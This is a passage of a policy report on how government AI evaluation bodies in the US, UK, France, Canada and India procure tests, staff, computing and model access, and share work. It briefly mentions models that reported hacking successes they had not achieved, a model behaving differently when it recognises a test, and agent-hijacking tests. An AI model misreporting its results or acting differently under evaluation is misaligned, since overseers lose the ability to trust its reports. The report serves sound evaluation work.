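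The specification has no budget for maintenance after the contract ends in July. The standard terms include a 90-day warranty, but it covers only obvious defects, so it wouldn't apply to a shortcut that no one has noticed or a test that has become too easy. The EU's three-year contracts are better in this respect. A body that can't commit for that long could at least agree a price in advance for repairs and for, say, 25 new programs a year.

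### Preventing and fixing failures

Slow buying can make a test useless before it arrives. Suppose the best model passes 40 of the 100 programs when the body decides to buy them, and the number failed by the best model at the time halves every six months. After a six-month competition and a 12-month contract, the best model would pass about 92, and the test could hardly distinguish it from its rivals. With a one-month call-off and three months of work, the best model would pass 62. The body can also take delivery in batches and ask for harder tasks if the latest models do too well on the early ones.

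An evaluation body should be careful about paying only for tasks that models fail, because a contractor under pressure could meet the target with broken tasks. No model can solve a task whose secret file is missing, for example. The simplest protection is to accept a task only after a human expert has solved it.

A leaked test is harder to detect than one that is too easy. The contractor may not be responsible for a leak, because testing a closed model usually means sending the questions to its developer's computers. To check for a leak, a body can compare a model's scores on the old programs with its scores on unused ones of similar difficulty. If a model passed 80 of 100 old programs and 15 of 25 new ones, the gap would be 20 percentage points with a standard error of nearly 11, which would be suspicious but not conclusive. With 100 new programs and the same pass rates, the standard error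 would be about 6 points, and a leak would be a much more likely explanation than chance. A reserve of 25 can therefore reveal only a large leak, and a body that suspects a leak will need to buy more programs quickly.

Dependence on one supplier tends to develop gradually. DSIT justified the Avella contract in June 2026 by the need for "immediate continuity of delivery", which suggests that changing supplier would have interrupted UK AISI's work. An evaluation body can avoid this dependence by owning the code, keeping an engineer who can run it, and giving a second supplier a small part of each large job. That costs more in the short term, but a supplier that knows it can be replaced has a reason to keep its prices reasonable.

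Tests from several governments are not independent checks if the same people wrote them. SecureBio works for both the US center and the EU AI Office, and licenses its tests to several developers. SaferAI has reviewed UK AISI's methods and is helping to assess risks for the EU. Sharing scarce experts is efficient, but if the Virology Capabilities Test had a serious flaw, American and European officials could draw the same wrong conclusion and take each other's results as confirmation.

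The easiest mistake to make in a contract is to pay for the number of tasks. A contractor paid £1,000 per program could design 20 programs and make five slightly different versions of each. If a model's results on versions of the same program had a correlation of $\rho = 0.8$, the 100 programs would be worth only

$$\frac{100}{1+(5-1)\times 0.8} \approx 24$$

independent ones, and the standard error of a 62% score would rise from 4.9 points to about 10. The contractor would have delivered exactly what the order asked for. UK AISI's aim of massively increasing its number of evaluations carries the same risk, although it may well have checked them carefully.

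More tasks don't help if nobody knows what they measure. *Measuring Biological Capabilities and Risks of AI Agents* points out that the meaning of a biology result depends on design choices that evaluators often leave undocumented. A body should therefore make documenting those choices a condition of payment. For a £100,000 order, it might pay £20,000 for a successful pilot, £50,000 when the test passes an independent review, and the last £30,000 after its own staff have used the test on two or three models and read the logs. Small firms may struggle to wait for the final payment, so the body should set a date for it and pay by then even if its own work is late.

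## Obtaining staff, computing power and access to models

An evaluation body that has bought a good test still needs people to run it, computers to run it on and a model to test. Computing power for ordinary tests is the easiest to get, because cloud companies rent it to anyone who can pay. Skilled staff are harder to hire, especially for the US center, which has little money and employs only US citizens. Access to unreleased models is the least certain, because in the United States and the United Kingdom it depends on the developers' consent.

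### Staff numbers and turnover

The US center had 20 to 30 full-time employees in 2026, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. Funding of $10 million a year would pay for 22 people, which is within that range. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy, operations and strategy staff, according to its website.

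Neither body appears to publish a turnover rate. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the US center had "experienced departures", but did not give a number. If the administration moves three senior officials to the White House, as Reuters reported it was planning to, the center will lose 10–15% of its staff at once. On September 30, none of the center's six teams was hiring, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. With 25 people, the teams would average about four each.

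UK AISI's leadership has also changed. In May 2026 it had an interim director, Adam Beaumont, who came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, left that full-time job at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Keeping a departing leader in a lesser role is an easy way to retain some of their knowledge, but someone else has to supervise the daily technical work.

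### Hiring directly

US agencies can use direct-hire authority, a faster procedure for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. The center used it in a notice on USAJOBS, the federal job site, for a specialist to evaluate US and foreign models. NIST passes every applicant who meets the minimum requirements to the hiring manager, without ranking them. It can extend the appointment for up to four years without another competition. But it may impose a one-year trial period, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person "advances the public interest".

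Direct hiring saves time but doesn't raise pay. In December 2025, NIST advertised a vacancy at the center paying $120,579 to $195,200, with the upper figure set by the ceiling of the general federal pay scale. The America First Policy Institute puts the median pay of software engineers at AI companies above $500,000. Bonuses can add 25% to a federal salary, or 50% with the approval of the government's personnel office, but total pay on the general scale is capped at $250,600, about half that median. New employees may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, which could cost someone who joined an AI developer early far more than the pay cut.

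Agencies can pay more through other routes. IFP expects the center to need them for senior researchers and team leaders, and suggests using NIST's separate pay scales for senior scientific staff or appointments outside the normal competitive system. The personnel office can also approve "critical position pay" above the usual maximum. These routes allow higher pay but don't fund it, which is a problem for a $10 million center.

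UK AISI pays above the normal civil service scale by adding a technical allowance to the base salary. *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for its red team, lists most offers at between £65,000 and £145,000. At the lowest grade listed, the base salary was £39,850 and the allowance was £25,150 to £35,150. The employer's pension contribution is 28.97% of the base salary only, or about £11,500 at that grade.

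UK AISI has several times as many technical staff as the US center, probably mainly because its budget is larger. Pay does not explain the difference, since the top British salary is worth about $195,000, almost exactly the American ceiling. UK AISI can also recruit from a larger pool, because it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to its careers page. The America First Policy Institute says that most staff at US developers are foreign nationals. If that is right, the US center's citizenship rule excludes most of the people with the best experience.

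The British approach has a drawback for secret work, because security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest level usually requires ten. A researcher hired from abroad could start testing public models immediately but might wait years to see classified material on pathogens.

### Borrowing people

An evaluation body can also borrow specialists it couldn't hire permanently. In the US, the main way to borrow people from outside government is through the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), which lets universities, non-profits and federally funded research centers lend staff to an agency. The two sides can share the cost. An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more. But the scheme doesn't cover employees of ordinary companies, where most AI specialists work.

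A detail is a loan of an employee from one government agency to another. In a "non-reimbursable" detail, the home agency continues to pay the employee's salary, so the arrangement is more attractive to an evaluation body with little money than to the agency lending the employee. Details are probably the best way to get people who already have clearances and know the classified parts of a subject.

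In NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a December 2025 call for experts, the center also offered guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits. A guest researcher's home institution normally continues to pay them. Under its Professional Research Experience Program (PREP), NIST can also give a university an award to employ a researcher who works at NIST. In *NIST PREP Research Associate in Transforming the NIST Publishing Process*, SURA, an association of universities, advertised a part-time post at $70 to $85 an hour, or about $146,000 to $177,000 a year at full-time hours. SURA has also advertised a PREP post for developing a demonstration of reproducible AI evaluations.

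University-paid posts might let the center work with foreign specialists. NIST's computing laboratory has research associates who are paid through a partner university. NIST prefers US citizens for these posts but encourages others to apply. It is unclear whether the center could do the same, and security work would probably still require citizenship.

Fellowships bring in people at an earlier stage of their careers. The center's Applied Systems team, which studies how AI performs in real workplaces, takes part in the National Research Council's associateship program, which takes applications in February and August. A much larger program, the US Tech Force, places cohorts of 1,000 fellows in federal agencies for one or two years, and the agencies pay them. Over 35,000 people expressed interest in its first month. The government planned teams of 30 to 40 fellows at most large agencies, each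 larger than the center's entire staff.

The table compares the routes in the United States. Its last column gives the loss that is most likely to hurt.

| Route | Who pays | How long | What leaves with the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | The center | A term that NIST can extend for up to four years | How the tests work and why staff built them that way |
| IPA assignment | The center and the home organisation | Up to two years, plus two more | Research methods, though the center can often still consult the person |
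| Detail | The home agency, unless the center reimburses it | By agreement, often for months | Classified knowledge and contacts |
| Guest researcher | Usually the home institution | By agreement | Skill with one method or tool |
| University post (PREP) | NIST, through the university | Depends on the project | Undocumented code and data |
| Fellowship | Usually the host agency | Usually one to two years | An unfinished project |

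Even when another organisation pays the salary, short stays lose a large share of their time to training and handover. If a newcomer needs three months to learn the tests and one month to hand them over, that takes up a sixth of a two-year stay, compared with a twelfth of a four-year stay. A small body should therefore use borrowed staff mostly for subject knowledge, such as virology, and have permanent employees maintain the test code. It also needs rules on conflicts of interest, because a borrowed specialist may return to an organisation that sells tests or works with developers.

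IFP treats IPA assignments and details as stopgaps that could not sustain even its limited version of the center. It would prefer Congress to provide more money and pass the EPIC Act, which would create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit through which companies, philanthropies and others could support NIST's work, including large fellowship programmes. A foundation could spend more flexibly than a federal agency, and could perhaps pay a fellow whom the center couldn't afford. But some of the money might come from companies whose models the center tests. Members introduced the bill in the last Congress and again in the current one. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

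### Where the computing comes from

Commercial cloud services are the obvious source of computing power for tests of open-weight models that involve nothing secret. In early 2026 the US center looked for companies to host such models, Hansen reports in *NIST Seeks Industry to Host AI Models for National Security Reviews*. NIST wanted a supplier that could set up newly released models quickly, check that they ran accurately, handle sudden surges in use, and keep none of the data. These demands are sensible, because a badly configured copy would make a model look weaker than it is, and stored data could leak the test questions. NIST hoped to award a contract by the fiscal year's third quarter, which ended in June, but does not seem to have announced one.

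National research computers cost users less but are less convenient. In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation set up an operations center for the National AI Research Resource, which provides computing to researchers. The University of California San Diego and the University of Texas at Austin will run the center jointly (Jamison, 2026, *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource*). University evaluators could use such machines to develop methods, but they are less suitable for urgent tests because researchers usually have to apply for time and share the machines with others. There is no public sign that the US center has reserved any of this capacity.

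Evaluation bodies need other agencies' secure machines for classified tests, and these machines are scarce. In 2025 US Central Command, which runs military operations in the Middle East, acquired 28 of Nvidia's H100 chips for classified work. Its chief data officer knew of nobody else in the Defense Department with as much capacity on classified networks. FAS considers 128 chips the minimum for a secure evaluation facility, so evaluation bodies that borrow classified machines may have to wait behind military users.

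Companies can also give credits for using their models. In October 2026 the British government announced up to £200 million of credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The lab is separate from UK AISI and will use AI to detect biological threats. Credits are less useful to an evaluation body than the same amount of cash, because a credit from OpenAI can't pay for testing a Chinese model or renting chips. Credits also come from companies that the body may have to criticise.

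UK AISI does not seem to publish its computing costs or the number of chips it uses. The Treasury gave it an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards, but did not say how much was for computing or how many years the money would cover. If computing took the same share as in IFP's model of the US center, about 7%, a rough guess is that it would get about £8 million. UK AISI's large research programme could easily need more.

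### What a test campaign costs

The 5,000 runs of the hypothetical test (100 programs, ten attempts at each, five set-ups) give an idea of the amounts. Suppose the model takes $n$ steps in each run, and every step adds $k$ tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) to the record. The model writes half of these, and the rest are results from its tools. Because the model rereads the record at every step, the cost of one run is roughly

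$$\frac{n^2k}{2}\,p_{\text{in}}+\frac{nk}{2}\,p_{\text{out}}$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the prices of a token read and a token written. Assume 100 steps, 1,000 tokens per step, and prices of $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. A run then costs $25 for reading and $1.25 for writing, and the campaign costs about $131,000.

Many companies charge less for text that the model has read before, and a 90% discount on that text would cut the cost to about $21,000. However, the reading cost grows with the square of the number of steps, so allowing 200 steps would raise the undiscounted cost to $512,500. The time limit is therefore one of the most important budget decisions, and a body with little money may be tempted to set it so low that the model looks weaker than it is.

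Renting chips could be cheaper for an open-weight model. If 16 chips at $3 an hour each could handle 20 one-hour runs at a time, they would finish the 5,000 runs in 250 hours for $12,000, assuming the chips stay busy and the model is quick to set up. Hosting the model also keeps the questions away from its developer.

Under IFP's percentages, the US center would have about $700,000 a year for computing. At the undiscounted price, four campaigns like this, or one with 400 programs, would use three-quarters of it. Ordinary computing is therefore a manageable constraint for the center.

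Reading the results can cost more than producing them. Reading all 5,000 records at 20 minutes each would take 1,667 hours. That would cost about $324,000, based on IFP's $350,000 per employee and 1,800 working hours a year. Reading a random 5% would cost about $16,000 and would probably reveal any common shortcut. Another AI model could screen the rest, but its tokens would add to the cost.

### What developers agree to

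The US center gets early access to models through voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). NIST had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match the center's newer mandate. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations under such agreements, some on unreleased advanced models.

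NIST summarised what the agreements allow in slides from March 2026. The center gets privileged access before and after release, so it can find a problem early and later check whether the public version still has it. It shares its results with the developer confidentially, so the developer can improve the model's safeguards before attackers learn about the weakness. The developer also waives its terms of service, which would normally forbid evaluators from trying to bypass the safeguards.

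Developers also frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. If a model could solve 62 of the 100 programs but refused half of all requests to attack software, regardless of difficulty, it would score about 31%. A ministry could learn little from that score about what a criminal could do after getting around the refusals. A version without safeguards would score 62%. The center needs both scores, because the second measures the model's ability and the first helps show how well the safeguards work.

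The May agreements also allow testing in classified environments and let evaluators from other agencies take part, which matters most for biological and chemical tests.

Access to models in Britain is also voluntary. UK AISI has no regulatory power, and its researchers are not told how developers train their top models, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Without that information, it is hard to tell whether a model saw a test question in training. UK AISI has a newer research agreement with Google DeepMind, which the institute describes as an expansion of their partnership.

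Developers that give an evaluation body access to their models get testing that they might otherwise have to pay a security firm a lot to do. UK AISI's testing had found "a large number of AI model vulnerabilities" by March 2026, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An evaluation body's best argument for access is therefore probably a good reputation for finding problems and keeping them confidential.

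### What is not public, and what happens if a developer declines

NIST has described the US agreements but does not appear to have published their texts. Several important terms are therefore unknown:

- how long before release the center receives a model, and for how many days it can test it
- whether it gets the final version or an earlier one
- whether it can see the model's full reasoning or its weights
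- who pays for the computing
- whether either side can end the agreement without notice

The first two terms could determine whether a test is worth doing. If the center received an early version of a model five days before release, it could run the 100 programs but would have little time to read the records, and the developer might still change the model afterwards. NIST could publish these terms without revealing anything about a particular model, which would make its figure of 40 evaluations much easier to interpret.

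A developer that declines faces no penalty under these agreements. The center can use the model as an ordinary customer after its release, but it would have to follow the company's terms unless it had a waiver, and it would have no version with reduced safeguards. The government could make testing a condition of buying a model. This would give developers who want federal customers a reason to cooperate, but would have little effect on a developer that sells mainly to the public.

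An evaluation body can also learn something about closed models by testing open-weight ones. In cyber tests, UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing the open models could help evaluators develop methods for closed models they can't access. But it would not show what the newest closed model can do, which is usually what the government wants to know.

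### Testing without exchanging secrets

Some developers might refuse access because they fear losing their model, and an evaluation body may be unwilling to show them its test. In March 2026 the US center signed a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) with OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source software for computing on data held by different organisations. According to NIST's *Announcement* (2026), they will use OpenMined's software, including a program called PySyft, to study how to run evaluations when the model, the test or other data must stay confidential.

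PySyft's usual method protects data that stays on its owner's server. An outside researcher gets artificial data in the same format and uses it to write analysis code. The owner inspects the code and, if it is acceptable, runs it on the real data and returns only the result. A hospital could use this to let the center measure how well an AI tool worked on patient records without handing over the records. But the owner sees the researcher's code, so the method alone doesn't protect any secret test questions in it.

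To keep both sides' material secret, they can use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose memory even the machine's operator cannot read. NIST has not said which technique the center and OpenMined will use, but an evaluation in an enclave would work roughly like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that will run the test, and on exactly what it may output.
2. They load the program into the enclave, and the chip produces a signed statement identifying it.
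3. Each side checks the statement to make sure that nobody has changed the program.
4. The developer sends the encrypted model and the evaluator sends the encrypted test. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. The program runs the test, releases the agreed output and deletes everything else.

The hardest decision is what the enclave should release. If it released only the score, such as 62%, the evaluator could not tell whether the model had used accidental shortcuts. It would be better to give the evaluator the full records and the developer only the total score. The evaluator would then see the model's answers, as any customer does, but not its weights, and the developer would never see the questions. The two sides would also have to limit repeated tests, because a developer that received total scores for 100 tasks and then for 99 of them could work out the result on the missing one.

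Even with an enclave, both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Large models may also need many chips working together, which makes the system harder to secure. Testing an AI agent also requires putting the sealed-off computers and tools inside the protected system. The technique is therefore likely to work first for simple question sets, such as a private biology test. As of early December 2026, NIST does not seem to have published any results from the collaboration.

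## Dividing the work among several public bodies

Other parts of government already have much of what an evaluation body cannot buy or hire. Security agencies have hackers and classified data, energy departments have nuclear scientists, and health agencies have biologists. But these organisations have other work to do, so someone has to set the priorities, divide up the tests and combine the results. The United States gave this coordinating role to its evaluation body in 2024 and has since moved part of it to the National Security Agency (NSA). France gave it to two government offices that are not laboratories. Canada and India have hubs that pass much of the research to universities.

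### What a coordinator has to do

Without coordination, agencies tend to test what they already know. If three of four agencies have good computer-security teams, a government could easily end up with three hacking tests and no chemistry test. The coordinator has to choose the questions that matter most to the government and find the best agency to answer each one. It should itself run any test that no other agency has a particular reason to run. The US center, for example, built its own test of agent hijacking, in which an attacker tries to take over an AI agent through material the agent reads. It copied an office suite and filled it with thousands of realistic files, according to NIST. That work needed no classified data, so there was little reason to give it to another agency.

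The coordinator also spares developers duplicate requests. If four agencies each deal separately with five developers, they need 20 sets of contacts and agreements. If each agency and developer deals only with the coordinator, they need nine. This matters most where testing is voluntary, because a developer that has to answer the same questions four times may stop cooperating.

Secrets are harder to keep when more agencies share the work. The government wants to protect its classified data, the developer its model, and the test's writers their questions. The coordinator decides who sees what. It needs at least a few staff with security clearance, because otherwise a security agency could tell it that a model is dangerous but could not explain why.

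Those staff also have to combine the findings, and averaging is usually a bad way to do it. If a model passes 20% of the hacking tasks and answers 70% of a set of dangerous virology questions correctly, the average of 45% is meaningless. Reporting each result separately and agreeing beforehand on what would cause concern is better. But if one bad result out of four raises an alarm, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1-0.95^4$, or 19%. The agencies could reduce that chance by repeating any test that produces a bad result before they report it.

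The last job is to represent the country to foreign evaluation bodies, which want one contact who can agree on a joint test and say which agency will run it. The US center had a memorandum of understanding with UK AISI by March 2026, so UK AISI doesn't have to find the right person in each American department.

### The US task force

The US center set up a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) in November 2024. In March 2026 the center chaired it, and the other members were:

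- the Department of Homeland Security, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency
- the Department of Energy
- the Department of War (formerly Defense)
- the NSA
- the National Institutes of Health

NIST described the center as the government's central hub for testing models. NIST gave the task force the goals of coordinating the agencies' research and testing under the center's leadership, using their expertise for evaluations in different fields of national security, and passing the findings to agencies that can use them.

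The design has three advantages. The center already has agreements with developers, and those it signed in May 2026 let evaluators from other agencies take part, so a developer does not need a separate contract with each agency. The members cover most of the subjects that worry governments. The Department of Energy has national laboratories with classified computers, which the center could not afford to build.

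This arrangement is weak because the chair cannot give orders to the other members. The center has 20 to 30 employees and belongs to the Department of Commerce, while the other members are large departments and agencies with their own chains of command. If the National Institutes of Health need their virologists for an outbreak, the center can only ask for them back. If a test needs all five partners and each independently has a 90% chance of delivering on time, the chance that they all do is $0.9^5$, or 59%. The center can improve the odds by asking only the agencies it needs, which for most models is probably one or two.

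It is hard to tell how well TRAINS works, because the center has not said how many of the 40 or more evaluations it had completed by May 2026 involved other agencies. Still, having one chair is better than having several leaders, which is the arrangement for another task in the administration's AI Action Plan. The Department of War, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST are all supposed to lead work on new standards for high-security AI data centres.

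### The order of June 2026 and the NSA

The center lost part of its leading role on June 2, 2026, when the White House published President Trump's executive order on advanced AI. The order sets up classified cyber testing and lets the NSA director decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The table shows which public bodies handle each of the main questions about a new model under this arrangement.

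| Question | Who answers it | The US center's part |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do in classified cyber tests? | Security agencies | NIST's director advises on the process |
| Is it a covered frontier model? | The NSA director | No part in the final decision |
| Does it pose cyber, biological or chemical risks in unclassified tests? | The US center | Leads the tests |
| Can attackers hijack agents that use it? | The US center | Builds and runs the tests |
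| Should a federal agency buy it? | The agency | Supports evaluation through the General Services Administration |

Dividing the work by secrecy makes sense for hacking, because the NSA knows much more than the center about what well-defended networks look like and what real attackers can do. The order's classified process covers only cyber operations, so the NSA leads only there, and biology and chemistry stay with the center and its partners.

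However, there is some overlap because the center still tests hacking with unclassified tasks. Two parts of the government may therefore measure much the same ability with different tools and time limits, and a developer might get two requests for access and two different results.

The NSA's role has grown since the order. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on August 27 that the agency was taking a key role in the government's new voluntary testing programme. The official, the NSA's deputy director, did not say which companies were taking part. Access to all models would go well beyond the few the order mainly concerns. A good argument for it is that nobody can know whether a model crosses the threshold until someone tests it. But the center could run the first tests and send only the strongest models to the NSA, which would save the agency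 time and spare developers a second set of requests.

President Trump announced a further coordinator, the "Super Intelligence Force", on October 4, after meeting the leaders of the largest US AI companies the week before, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due on February 1, 2027.

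So far the Force does not seem to have changed who tests what. Its announced job is to analyse and report, and it could recommend anything from a larger role for the center to moving all security testing to the intelligence agencies. It could also help settle disputes between the center and the NSA, which TRAINS has no obvious way to do. But Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and has no authority over the Department of Commerce, so the mediator would come from the NSA's side. The reported plan to move three senior officials from the center to the White House would bring more testing experience to policy decisions, but it would leave the center with fewer people to argue its case or run its tests.

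### France's coordinator without a laboratory

INESIA, the French institute, is an agreement between four existing bodies to work together. These members, ANSSI, Inria, LNE and PEReN, provide its researchers and engineers. Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025) explains that INESIA has no legal personality. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works for the prime minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE), part of the economy ministry, jointly steer the four members.

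This gives the coordinators more power over some members than others. ANSSI belongs to the SGDSN, so the SGDSN can give it instructions. Inria and LNE have their own management and budgets, so the SGDSN mostly has to persuade them. The two lead offices may also have different priorities, since one is responsible for security and the other for helping French companies grow.

The SGDSN also coordinates agencies' work on cyberattacks, disinformation and other hostile acts by foreign states. One of its directors, Agnès Romatet-Espagne, told a parliamentary committee in May 2026 that each agency is responsible for the field in which it has technical expertise, and that the SGDSN gets the agencies to work together so that they have a common view (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées*, 2026). INESIA seems to follow the same model.

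The members divide the work roughly by speciality. ANSSI brings knowledge of real cyberattacks, Inria leads the research programme, PEReN knows digital regulation, and LNE has long experience of testing AI systems. They also work in smaller groups. For example, ANSSI, Inria and PEReN published a technical report on AI and cybersecurity in December 2026, without LNE as a co-author. Boero (2026) reports in *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux* that they had models look for flaws in the Linux operating system and control the fans in a replica of a road tunnel. The models produced impressive results but also reported successes they had not achieved.

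These tests show why specialists are useful. A small general-purpose evaluation body would probably not own a replica of a tunnel's control system. It might also accept a model's report of a successful break-in that an experienced security engineer would check.

INESIA's plans have become more focused on security. In early 2025 Inria expected it to cover all AI systems that the EU's AI Act would regulate, including ordinary ones. The institute was to supply measures and test protocols for legal requirements such as robustness and transparency. There would also be new tests in French, and Inria was preparing a public ranking of language models that used questions from the baccalauréat, the French school-leaving exam.

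By December 2026 INESIA was presenting work on cybersecurity, AI agents, chemical and biological risks, and the manipulation of information, according to ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA*. All of this work was meant to help the state respond to national security risks, although it also supports the AI Act. The change probably reflects the progress of AI models and the SGDSN's leadership. It seems a sensible choice for a network with limited time, but French companies that hoped for help with the AI Act may have to rely more on LNE's services.

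For 2027, ANSSI gives five priorities:

- better evaluation methods
- French expertise in attacking models to find their weaknesses
- following up the diagnosis of incidents
- closer links with other French evaluators
- more technical work with foreign evaluation bodies

These are reasonable aims, but none has a number or a date, so it will be hard to tell at the end of 2027 whether INESIA achieved them. A list of the models it intends to test, with a lead agency for each subject, would be more useful to its partners.

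### France's speed and budget

INESIA was slow to publish. Its first work came out on December 7, 2026, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026). That was 22 months after its inauguration. A year earlier, the national audit court, the Cour des comptes, still counted it among the initiatives that the government had to put into practice (*La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle*, 2025). The delay is surprising because INESIA's four members already had staff and had worked together on these subjects for over a year before the launch. They were not idle, and Indiplomacy reported that France supplied cybersecurity data for an early international joint test. But using existing organisations seems to have saved less time than one might expect.

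One reason may be money. INESIA does not appear to have a published budget, though LNE says that France 2030, the government's investment plan, supports it. In September 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI, also under France 2030, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026). Inria had listed building such a programme among INESIA's tasks, so the network will probably benefit, although the money is for research rather than for running the institute. If the programme lasted four years, it would provide about €3.4 million a year, much less than the US center's $10 million.

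Announced funding can also take a long time to reach recipients. The Cour des comptes found that by June 30, 2025, France had used only 35% of the €1.1 billion budgeted for its 2023–2025 national AI strategy. The court blamed slow starts to most of the schemes and also called the strategy's governance complex.

A coordinator without its own money cannot pay a busy member to put AI tests first, and ANSSI is busy. La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026) reports that in August 2026 ANSSI was in heavy demand to assess products and systems that use AI, and was seeking an outside opinion on how to carry out future evaluations. Asking outsiders is good practice, though LNE could presumably have given an opinion too. ANSSI may have wanted someone independent of INESIA, or LNE may have had no time either.

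### Canada and India

Canada and India also divide the work, but they give it mainly to researchers. Canada gave its AI Safety Institute an initial C$50 million over five years. The National Research Council, a federal organisation, carries out projects that the government chooses, while the research charity CIFAR funds academics who propose their own. This division is sensible because a ministry can have an urgent question studied without waiting for an academic to propose a project on it.

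Most of the academic projects do not test the most capable models. Two teams that CIFAR chose in 2025 are working on AI-generated evidence in court and on language models that treat some dialects worse than others. These subjects are useful, and universities have good access to the people affected, but the work would not help a minister decide how to respond to a model that can break into computer networks.

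India has much less money for this work. In March 2024 its government approved ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion) for a five-year national AI programme, but only ₹20.46 crore (about $2.5 million) was for safe and trusted AI. By the end of 2025 it had selected 13 projects in two rounds, including work on making a model forget data, detecting deepfakes and testing language models for security flaws. An equal split of the entire $2.5 million would give each project about $190,000, enough for a small research team but not for a permanent testing service.

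The hub is a good way to involve many institutions cheaply, especially in India, which has more languages than any single laboratory could test. It also trains people the government might later hire. But the hub has to turn separate research projects into something a ministry can use, and a project on deepfakes and one on making models forget data do not combine into a finding about any particular model.

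### One model under each arrangement

Suppose a developer tells a government that it will release a new model in 30 days. The government wants to know whether the model can break into ordinary business software and whether it gives dangerous advice about biological viruses. The government has the 100-program test described earlier and a private set of virology questions that experts have to grade.

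In the United States, the developer would contact the center under its existing agreement. The center could start on the 100 programs within a few days, and could ask the National Institutes of Health for two virologists to grade the answers. The classified cyber tests would probably cause the longest delay, because the model has to run on a machine that can hold classified data, and such machines are scarce. If setting up the machine took 15 days and the final report took five, the security agencies would have ten days left for testing.

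The center might then find that the model passes 62 of the 100 programs, while the NSA finds that it makes no progress against a well-defended network. Both could be right because the targets are different, but center staff without clearance could not see the NSA's evidence. The NSA director would decide whether the model counted as covered. Nobody has comparable power over the virology result, so the center would have to write that part of the finding and persuade the developer to act on it.

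In France, the delay could come at the beginning. INESIA cannot sign a confidentiality agreement because it does not legally exist, so the developer would need an agreement with the state or with each member that would see the model. If lawyers took two weeks to arrange this, almost half the time would be gone. ANSSI could then run the hacking test. The virology questions would be harder to assign, because none of the four members specialises in biological weapons, and the SGDSN would probably have to ask experts at the defence ministry.

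The hardest disagreement in France might be over what to do with the results. If the developer were French, the SGDSN might want to warn other agencies immediately, while the DGE might want to give the company time to fix the problem. The two offices answer to different ministers, so only the prime minister could settle a serious dispute. INESIA could avoid much of this by signing agreements with the main developers in advance that specify who gets the results and when.

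Under the hub arrangement, Canada's National Research Council might start quickly, since it is a government body. A university team would probably miss the deadline, because the hub would have to find a virologist who was free, agree on a contract and make sure that students could not see the model or the questions. The researchers might also want to publish, while the government would want to keep the questions private so it could reuse them on the next model. India's hub would have the same problems and less money to solve them. Universities would be more useful if they wrote the virology questions a year in advance and helped train the graders. Government staff could then run the test when a model arrived.

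### One strong center or a network

The best argument for one strong centre is that responsibility would be clear. Developers would have one contract, ministers would have one person to call, and staff would see all the results together. If a model behaved differently whenever it recognised a test, people running hacking, biology and persuasion tests in the same office might notice a pattern that agencies running one test each could easily miss.

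In *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, the think tank Institut Montaigne argued for a single body in France. It wanted an AI authority whose main job would be to evaluate the performance and risks of the most advanced models, starting with an evaluation centre in 2024. It argued that France was falling behind Britain, the United States and Singapore. INESIA took 22 months to publish its first work, which gives this argument some support. But a new authority would have needed a budget, a building and staff, and perhaps a law, so it might have been no quicker.

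Supporters of a network can reply that much of the necessary knowledge cannot be moved. A center could hire a former weapons scientist, but it would not get the classified data, the laboratory or the colleagues. Specialists who only test AI models also gradually lose touch with their field, whereas ANSSI's engineers see real attacks all the time. Losing people also disrupts a network less. The US center lost two directors between April and July 2026, but the NSA and the Department of Energy could carry on testing.

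For a small body, a network costs less than hiring its own specialists. Two specialists in each of four fields would cost the US center $2.8 million a year at the Institute for Progress's rate of $350,000 per person, or 28% of its budget. Employing two coordinators and paying for one person half-time at each of four agencies would cost $1.4 million. This comparison understates the network's cost, because the agencies would also have to provide the experts who do the testing. But many of those experts are already on the payroll, and a test might need them for only a few weeks.

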